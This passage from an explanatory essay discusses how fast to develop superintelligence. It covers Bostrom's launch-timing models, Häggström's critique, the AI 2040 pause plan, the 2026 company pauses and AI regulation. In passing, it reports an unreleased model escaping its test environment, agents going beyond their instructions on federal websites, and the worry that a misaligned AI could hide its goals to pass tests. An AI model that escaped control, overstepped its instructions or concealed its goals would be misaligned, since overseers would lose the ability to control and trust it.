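The first part is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well.

Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer at a rate of *sp*. It also adds risk at a rate of *m*(1 − *p*), since a disaster during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting therefore reduces the overall risk as long as *sp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), or equivalently, *p* is greater than *m*/(*m* + *s*).

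Suppose the launch risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its value each year. If the yearly danger to humanity is 0.1 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about one percentage point and adds about a tenth of a point of risk from the wait itself. Waiting stops improving the overall chance of survival when the launch risk reaches about 1 per cent, after some 23 years. Launching then gives an overall chance of survival of almost 97 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for an immediate launch.

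Now suppose that someone with 40 years left to live cares only about reaching the new era in person. Their yearly danger is about 2.5 per cent, so the first year of waiting costs them more than two points and still gains them only one. They should want the launch now. The facts about AI are the same in both cases, and only the definition of survival has changed:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait, starting from 10% |
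|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| A government that fears destruction in a war | 1% | 9% | 1 year |
| One person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 20% | None |

The yearly dangers to humanity and to the government are only illustrations, but they show how even a well-informed government that agreed with everyone else about the dangers of AI could have a selfish reason to launch it much earlier than would be best for humanity.

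### The case for a fairly quick launch

Bostrom works out when superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He thinks it could kill everyone, but he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will probably do so before long. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay alive by refusing to play. About 170,000 people already die every day, and without superintelligence nearly everyone now living will be dead within decades.

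His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, people would live an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97 per cent.

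This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a threshold of 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would be wise. Waiting for a safer launch might be much better.

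In Bostrom's models, it is usually best to launch the technology as soon as possible when the starting risk is low. When the risk is higher, it is best to wait, typically for less than ten years, though the delay can be longer if the risk is very high and safety research is slow.

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. In the survival model, with a starting risk of 10 per cent and a yearly danger to humanity of 0.1 per cent, the best wait is 23 years if safety improves at 10 per cent a year. It is only about 8 years at 50 per cent a year, because most of the risk is soon removed, and between 9 and 10 years at 1 per cent, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

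The best delay also depends on what people value. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and Bostrom finds that this kind of caution lengthens the best delay. Caring less about the distant future lengthens it too, since centuries of extra life then count for less. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, caring less about the future becomes a reason to launch sooner.

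Bostrom's main practical suggestion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. The best pause then often lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, developers should speed up now so that they can pause for longer later.

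A fixed pause might be too long or too short, so he also models a developer who tests the system repeatedly and decides based on the results. In this model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If it didn't improve between tests, a system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three in a row less than once in a hundred attempts. But a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk nearly three-quarters of the time. Tests like these can therefore identify a very dangerous system, but they can't show that a system is reasonably safe.

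The danger of waiting could also change. Bostrom thinks AI slightly short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them at first, because new weapons might spread quickly while new medicines go through trials. That would favour a shorter pause, but a breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer one. If deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90 per cent within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would die during a wait of less than ten years now.

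One of his simplifications exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. His models assume a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average life expectancy. But about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), only 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people alive today are decades from old age. Using 0.8 per cent instead in the survival model changes the advice from going now to waiting about three years, still without counting future generations.

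### One operation for everyone

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that it counts only people now alive. Bostrom says so openly and leaves future generations to later work. Häggström thinks this avoids responsibility, because policymakers may act on the first half of the analysis before the second exists. The complaint is a little harsh, since the paper's subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", but the omission makes an enormous difference. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations.

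Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Many also care about descendants who haven't been born. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive, and he expects the wishes of grandparents and grandchildren to roughly cancel out.

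Häggström's most serious objection is that the paper never mentions consent. Nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

The surgical comparison has a further weakness. If 8 billion people each had a separate operation with a 20 per cent risk of death, about 1.6 billion would die and the rest would survive. If they all shared one operation with the same risk, there would be a 20 per cent chance that everyone died. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases, so a calculation based on it gives the same result. Anyone who cares whether families, languages or humanity survive would strongly prefer the separate operations.

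Even if only existing people count, their interests conflict. In the survival model, with safety improving at 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years left would want a launch as soon as the risk fell below 50 per cent, while someone with sixty years left would wait until it fell to about 14 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He admits that the result would be different if the priority were giving everyone about 70 years of life, because the young would then have more to lose from an early disaster and the old would have less to gain from success.

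### A plan to wait until 2040

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to go much more slowly. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The group puts the chance of something like its "Plan A" happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

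They want the delay for two main reasons. They expect people to lose control of superintelligence if companies keep racing to build it. They also think success would be dangerous, because the leaders of one company might control the world's only superintelligent workforce for several months and could use it to take over. Bostrom's models mostly treat a launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds, so they leave out a launch that succeeds technically but produces a dictatorship.

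In the interview, Kokotajlo explains Plan A through four principles. The first is to buy time by banning runaway self-improvement. The second is to publish all research on how companies train AI, though customers' conversations would stay private. Openness would let outsiders check what values a company was building into its systems. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which serves the third principle, spreading AI widely.

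The fourth principle is that countries should be able to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal fails. If they kept building data centres for several years and the agreement then collapsed, they would resume the race with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, making it faster and more dangerous than before. Plan A therefore requires them to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down.

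Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other countries. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is practical because about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They also assume a secret project using smuggled chips would be too slow to overtake the open ones.

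Under Plan A, development would continue until the mid-2030s, then pause once AI can outperform top human experts. Companies would use this AI to help solve alignment before anyone went further, and the pause could continue indefinitely if they failed. Plan A and Bostrom's proposal are more alike than their conclusions suggest, since both would stop shortly before the most dangerous step and use very capable AI to make that step safer.

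They disagree mainly about how quickly that work would go. Bostrom expects large gains within months. Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. An AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to, so it could pass every test and still be dangerous. Developers might also have to discard several systems and start again. He thinks a billion human-level AI researchers running at 100 times human speed could perhaps solve the problem in a few years, but only if they were trustworthy.

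They also disagree about the size of the danger. At the present death rate, about 620 million people, nearly 8 per cent of the world's population, would die during a ten-year delay in superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. If AI turning on people meant that everyone died, Plan A would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points, which would far outweigh the deaths during the delay, even counting only people now alive. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent today, the delay would barely be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely.

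The number of deaths would probably be lower than this, because Plan A would spread expert-level AI years before superintelligence and people would use some of it in medicine. Kokotajlo considers the alternatives worse than a 15 per cent risk, but he still describes that risk as playing Russian roulette with everyone, the comparison that Bostrom rejects.

Bostrom doesn't offer policy recommendations, but he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move research into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Governments might also build a system of control that outlasts the danger. Plan A addresses some of these problems. It proposes open research to counter secret projects, and the destruction of new data centres to counter a faster race. It offers less protection against a pause that never ends, because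 it deliberately allows one.

The plan also depends on two rival governments wanting a deal. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Kokotajlo argues that an AI deal should appeal to both countries more than nuclear arms control did, because a superintelligence is more likely than a nuclear arsenal to turn on the country that built it or help its president become a dictator.

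His team has since become more interested in slowing American companies first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that this would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less advanced American models and methods to copy or steal.

### The delays of 2026

Companies have already made some much shorter delays. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help develop the tools for slowing down. It warned that competition prevents any single company or country from doing much alone.

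In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI explained that it also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

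OpenAI announced another pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

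Eleven days is a tiny fraction of Plan A's delay, but OpenAI used the time to fix a specific fault. In the survival model, *s* can be very high for a few days while engineers disconnect a dangerous system from the internet. A short pause helps much less with an unsolved problem, such as how to tell whether an AI is hiding its goals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That would base the pace on evidence, much as in Bostrom's model of repeated testing, though its value would depend on how well the evidence reveals hidden faults.

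Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident to prompt it. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the model, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

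Amodei called a six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and a company that keeps discovering better methods can make up most of the lost time later. The two assessments also measure different things, because Amodei was judging six weeks against companies' release schedules, while the AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

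Lifland expects more from a second measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. If the company did this throughout the most rapid period of progress, he estimates it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has suggested that a legal minimum for this wait might start at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

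Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn, but not much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so their similarity to Lifland's estimates is only weak confirmation.

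In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about how capable agents misbehave, but that current models provide plenty of useful evidence. This is an argument that *s* has risen, and a good reason to value time more now than in 2023. But a four-month delay is much shorter than the one or two years he hoped for.

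Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both positions depend on the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States couldn't gain the many years Lifland wants by slowing down alone.

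Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had previously compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After seeing the details, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison suits a step risk. A driver who can't see the edge will reach it at any speed, so slowing down helps only if the fog clears or the driver uses the extra time to locate the edge.

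### Harm that depends on the speed of change

All these models judge the best speed by its effect on survival or on the arrival of dangerous AI. They leave out harm from changing too quickly, which is neither a state risk nor a step risk. A diver running out of air has a reason to surface soon, but surfacing too fast causes decompression sickness. This harm depends on the rate of ascent, so it can injure a diver who would have surfaced safely at a slower pace.

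The same can happen in a labour market. Suppose that AI eliminates 20 million jobs, and that the economy can move 3 million people a year into comparable new ones. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, 2 million people need new jobs each year and the economy can keep up. If the same losses all come within two years, 14 million people are still waiting for new jobs at the end of the second year.

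A slower transition also leaves more time to correct mistakes. Plan A's eleven years would include American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Kokotajlo gives this as a reason for delay, telling Axios' *First look* that it would give society more time to prepare. Plan A treats mass job losses as one of the problems that extra time could ease.

But Plan A would still feel fast. In its scenario, the American economy grows by about 85 per cent in a single year in the early 2030s. Output per worker in industrialising Britain took sixty years to grow by about half that percentage. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have jobs. Kokotajlo expects people to be very well off materially, because a citizens' dividend would replace their wages. He is less sure about social life, which can change only as fast as people can think and learn, even with help from AI assistants.

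Slowing social change would not always be kinder. The handloom weavers' decline lasted for decades, and many of them would have been better off moving into decent new work faster. Delay helps people most if new jobs, income support and public services grow in the meantime. Otherwise it may only prolong their hardship.

Postponing superintelligence also does little to slow the spread of AI that already exists. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, its spread would transform society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Anthropic's six-week delay won't keep a law firm hiring junior lawyers for six more weeks. Plan A could bring some job losses forward, because it aims to spread AI widely before developers reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own research last, because that would keep the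 most dangerous AI further away, but people in those other jobs would face the upheaval sooner.

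## Rules and institutions for a period of change

Slowing a transition gives a government more time, but it still has to run a country where old and new systems operate side by side. Energy researchers treat this as a planning problem, because the old pipes and power stations have to keep people warm while engineers build their replacements.

### Two energy systems at once

Plans for clean energy usually describe today's system and the one people want by 2050. *Designing the mid-transition* (Grubert and Hastings-Simon, 2022) examines the decades in between, which it calls the *mid-transition*. During that time, the fossil and clean systems run side by side, and each is too small to meet everyone's needs but large enough to constrain the other (Grubert, *The Mid-Transition*).

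Emily Grubert, who teaches energy policy at the University of Notre Dame, gave examples on the podcast Resources Radio of how old and new energy systems constrain each other. Operators sometimes switch off solar panels on sunny days because older power plants would be hard to restart if they stopped. Gas plants have to power up and down more often as solar output changes. A town with half petrol cars and half electric ones may need chargers and nearly as many petrol stations as before. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, Grubert thinks disruption typically begins when the new technology has as little as 20 per cent of the market.

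A transition can be worse partway through than at its start or end, as a gas network shows. Suppose the pipes serving 100,000 homes cost $60 million a year to maintain, or $600 per home. If 40,000 households scattered across the city switch to electric heating, the company still has to maintain nearly every pipe, so the remaining 60,000 pay $1,000 each. The higher charge leads more of them to switch. When only 30,000 remain, each pays $2,000, and many are probably tenants who can't replace their own boilers.

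The same 40,000 households could switch without raising anyone's bill if they lived in the same areas. Suppose the network has ten districts, each with 10,000 homes and $6 million in annual costs. Closing four districts cuts the total to $36 million, and the other 60,000 households still pay $600 each. But every household in those four districts has to switch, including those that would rather not, so somebody needs the authority to set a closing date and the money to replace the boilers. If customers leave at random, keeping bills at $600 takes a subsidy of $24 million a year.

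Some old systems can't shrink smoothly. Grubert and Josh Lappen have studied how small a fossil fuel system can get before it fails, which they call its "minimum viable scale" (Grubert discussed it on the energy podcast Volts). A refinery makes petrol, diesel and jet fuel together, and a trade association of American refiners estimates that the average one needs to run at about 65 to 70 per cent of capacity. If drivers switch to electric cars, a refinery could close for lack of petrol customers while airlines still need its jet fuel.

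Backup systems can also fail for lack of use. Grubert's family left their petrol car idle for a couple of years, and it wouldn't start when they needed it for a long drive. During the Texas winter storm of 2021, many gas plants that people were counting on couldn't run because their owners hadn't prepared them for the cold or couldn't get gas.

Grubert wants governments to plan the closure of the old system together with the growth of the new one, and to specify how each depends on the other. Governments may have to coordinate, and sometimes pay for, plants that are no longer profitable but that people still depend on. This is difficult because it can be hard to distinguish spending that keeps an old pipeline safe from spending that extends its life. The old industry also needs new recruits for decades, though young people might reasonably avoid a career in it. Grubert suggests offering recruits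 a path to other work, such as sealing abandoned oil wells.

She also wants politicians to admit in advance that some things will get worse for a while. People will tend to blame blackouts and high prices on the new equipment they can see, even when the cause is a changing climate or an old plant that nobody maintained. Since nobody can predict every shortage, she would make sure people have housing, health care and somewhere warm to go, whatever the cause.

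Parts of this apply to AI. A hospital that lets AI read most of its scans and keeps a few radiologists for difficult cases is like a grid that keeps a gas plant for windless winter days. The radiologists cost a lot per scan, they may be out of practice when the hospital most needs them, and students may avoid the specialty long before hospitals can do without it.

Energy planners know roughly what they are building, but people planning for AI do not. A solar panel installed in 2035 will do much the same job as one installed today, so an engineer can estimate how much gas a city will still need. Nobody can estimate how many radiologists a hospital will need in 2035, because the AI will have changed many times by then. Many governments have also agreed, at least on paper, to stop using fossil fuels, whereas people disagree about whether they want AI to replace radiologists. Setting a closing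 date, the main remedy for the gas network, therefore makes little sense for AI, because nobody knows what should close.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it and customers rely on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

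American legislators acted too early in 1992, when they passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) contrast the law with the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think holds up better. Their view is debatable, because the same approach left governments with little control over social media by the time billions of people were using it.

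Collingridge wanted decisions that would be cheap to correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Suppose a government has to decide who pays when an AI agent makes an expensive mistake. If it decides now, it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the wrong rule, and replacing that rule later would cost £30 billion, so the expected cost is £15 billion. If it waits three years, it will know the right rule, but rewriting the contracts firms have signed by then will cost £20 billion. Acting now is therefore better by £5 billion. If the chance of error were 80 per cent, the expected cost of acting now would rise to £24 billion, and waiting would be better.

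Suppose the law warns firms from the start that the rule may change, and they write their contracts accordingly. If replacing the rule costs only £10 billion, the expected cost of acting now is £8 billion, even with an 80 per cent chance of error. This figure excludes any harm the wrong rule does before it is replaced, and some harm can't be corrected. Where such harm is small and correctable, making a rule easier to change can be worth more than predicting the future better.

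### Start dates and triggers

The most familiar way to deal with uncertainty is to pass a law now and delay its duties, so that firms can prepare and officials can write the detailed standards. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, took this approach with its special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets welfare benefits. Many of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

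Setting a start date for a rule means guessing that the technology, the firms and the officials will all be ready at the same time. Europe's standards were late, so there was a case for the amendment that postponed its safeguards for AI hiring systems by sixteen months. But employers can go on using AI to screen applicants without those safeguards during the delay, and if METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow more than twentyfold in that time. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and gave companies only about four months to comply. Banning one kind of product is much easier than setting standards for every hiring system in Europe.

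Legislators could save time by introducing the easy duties first. For example, an employer can tell applicants that an AI system has screened them, even if nobody has agreed on how to test the system for bias.

A rule can also take effect when a specified event happens rather than on a fixed date. Winter and Bullock recommend considering such *if-then commitments*. For example, a law could require a company to keep a model off the open internet once tests show that it can break into a hospital's network without help. The rule would place little burden on the company unless the ability appeared, and would apply however early that happened.

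This depends on measuring the ability well. If a law applied to models that could do 24-hour tasks, a company could cite METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, to argue that the law didn't apply, and a regulator could cite the same range to argue that it did. A legislature could settle the dispute in advance by applying the law whenever the top of the range passes the threshold. That would cover some models that can't do such tasks, but it would give companies a reason to pay for more precise tests.

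Simpler triggers go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A company could clearly get close to the best models without being covered by such a law. Winter and Bullock say DeepSeek's release would have made the threshold more or less obsolete. That slightly overstates the case, since the $6 million leaves out earlier research and the law would still have covered the most expensive models.

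They would rather let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. But this gives unelected officials more power over an important industry, and a rule that is easy to update is harder to rely on. SB 1047's drafters had considered a more flexible definition, and probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them.

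These triggers all measure models, but a transition also needs triggers that measure effects on people. American states, for example, already extend unemployment benefits when unemployment passes a set level, without requiring proof of what caused the layoffs.

### Rules that end

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that federal law override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The limit would have let Congress try a national approach without permanently blocking state laws. But AI changes quickly, and a state that spotted a new danger in the first month might have had to wait nearly three years to regulate it.

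What happens when a law expires also matters. After those three years, the states would have regained their powers. If a safety rule expires, companies no longer have to follow it, so its opponents can win by delaying the vote on renewal. Legislators should therefore put expiry dates on measures that would do more damage by staying too long than by ending too soon. These would include an emergency power to search private messages, but not a duty to report dangerous accidents.

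Legislators may also renew a law out of habit. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then kept renewing them until 2020.

A review clause is milder, and requires somebody to examine the law at intervals. British electricity shows why this is useful. In 1926 the government created a public board to build a national grid, because local companies weren't going to build one. By 1990 the grid existed, critics were complaining about high costs and political interference, and the government began selling the industry off. Public control may have been right for building the grid but wrong for running it. With AI, the equivalent change could come within a few years, and a review that took eighteen months to write might describe systems that nobody used any more. Reviewers would need the power to adjust details of the law themselves,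 which brings back the problem of unelected officials making rules.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call their strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Although the light regulation is cautious, the spending is radical, since they think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on being ready.

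One argument for preparing early is that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being a waste of money, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify it many times over. This reasoning is too broad, because people could use it to defend almost any AI programme, including two that contradict each other. Money is also not the only constraint, since a government cannot hire the same hundred experts twice, and a minister who spends a year setting up one agency has less time for another. But the modest version of the argument is strong, because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to share information, and a government that starts after an emergency will be late.

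Critics can object that avoiding strict rules isn't neutral. While officials prepare, companies sign contracts and hire lobbyists, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once serious dangers appear, but a government could always say that this moment hasn't come. They published the essay in April 2026, and by October OpenAI had paused training twice over its models' behaviour or abilities. Reasonable people could disagree about whether those pauses meant the moment had come. A strategy of keeping options open therefore needs its own if-then commitment, stating what evidence would show that preparation is no longer enough.

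A government can also make its own use of AI reversible. Suppose a ministry lets AI decide benefit claims. It could sign a two-year contract, keep the old records in a format that other systems can read, and have its staff decide one claim in ten. The staff would stay in practice, and the ministry could compare their decisions with the AI's. This costs more than full automation because the ministry is paying for two systems. After a couple of years without trouble, the finance ministry will probably want to cut the extra staff, since only a failure would show whether they are needed.

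### Monitoring and early preparation

These tools work only if officials know what is happening. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that the companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

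California and New York now require developers to publish their safety policies. This lets outsiders check the policies, but companies won't publish sensitive details, so Winter and Bullock also want confidential reports to the federal government, followed by independent audits. They also want better protection for whistleblowers. California's newest law protects only certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to deal with them. To be protected, a programmer who happened to discover a danger might have to show that the company had broken some other law, and releasing a dangerous model may not break any.

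The federal government has since tried a voluntary version. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It told companies to report incidents in which their AI misbehaves (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model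 safety’*.

Three months from accord to auditors is quick by government standards and much faster than Europe's timetable. But the companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, much as banks did with the credit-rating agencies before 2008. The accord also covers only the developers, so a government could learn about every escaped model and still not know how many hospitals had stopped training radiologists.

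Some institutions have to exist before anyone needs them, such as those MacAskill and Moorhouse propose for training officials and sharing power. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues start from the fact that a capability gets harder to restrict as more developers acquire it. They divide society's responses into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For an AI attack on a power grid, that could mean prosecuting hackers, securing the control systems and keeping generators at hospitals. Like Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience policy, these measures would also help against human attackers.

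Existing institutions can sometimes manage the risks of a new technology. In 1881, long before there were national electrical standards, New York's fire insurers published rules for wiring buildings, and insurers charged lower premiums to owners who followed such codes. Insurers could do this because fires were common enough for them to estimate the risk. They could probably price errors by an AI bookkeeper in the same way, but not a catastrophe that has never happened.

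Early preparation also reduces how much a government has to improvise after an accident. When overhead wires killed several people in New York in the late 1880s, Thomas Edison used the alarm to call for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. The better remedy was to bury the wires, which required the city to switch off most of its electricity for a while. After a serious AI accident, companies will have remedies ready that would hurt their rivals. A regulator with its own experts and a draft already written would find these proposals easier to resist.

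An institution can be ready for the wrong problem, as in Forethought's example of a small licensing ministry in a country that AI has already transformed. Investments in people and information are probably the safest, because a government can move them from one problem to another.

### Rules for releasing a model

American policy on advanced AI has focused on when models are released. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not a licensing system. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De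 Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

The episode shows that a government can act quickly and reverse itself within three weeks using powers it already has. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Being able to reverse a decision is much less useful if nobody can learn from it. If nobody outside knows why officials withdrew a model or what changed their minds, companies can't predict the next decision and the public can't tell a safety measure from a political favour.

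*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more open alternatives now before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Trahan's revised bill drops the three-year override she proposed in June.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Direct limits on the pace of development |
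|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is closest to existing practice, since it would write the present informal licensing into law. A licence can keep a dangerous product off the market, but it comes too late to prevent dangers that arise inside the company before release. For example, OpenAI hadn't released the model that escaped its test environment in the summer. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this by having evaluators test models before the company's own staff use them.

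The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require continued human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would, in effect, allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three bills that would regulate the speed of the transition, at least in the laboratories where the transition starts.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The government's power to order an emergency halt would sensibly start almost at once, but until the evaluators arrive, officials would depend largely on the companies to tell them about an emergency. Reporting duties could start within weeks and would make the early power much more useful. The delay may grow, because bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse and their sponsors have to start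 again.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills deal only with developing and releasing models. A month of testing could show whether a model helps people make a weapon, but not what happens when thousands of firms stop hiring trainees in the same year. Europe's high-risk duties, which it has postponed, are closer to a policy for the transition because they apply to the AI that employers and welfare offices use. They require trained people to oversee these systems, which gives organisations a reason to keep staff who understand the work.

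Nobody has an AI equivalent of Grubert's plan for the old gas network. Such a plan would list the human skills that AI systems still depend on for backup, specify how many people need to keep each skill, and fund their training until the backup is no longer needed. It would need to be revised far more often than the gas plan.

### A conference changes its rules

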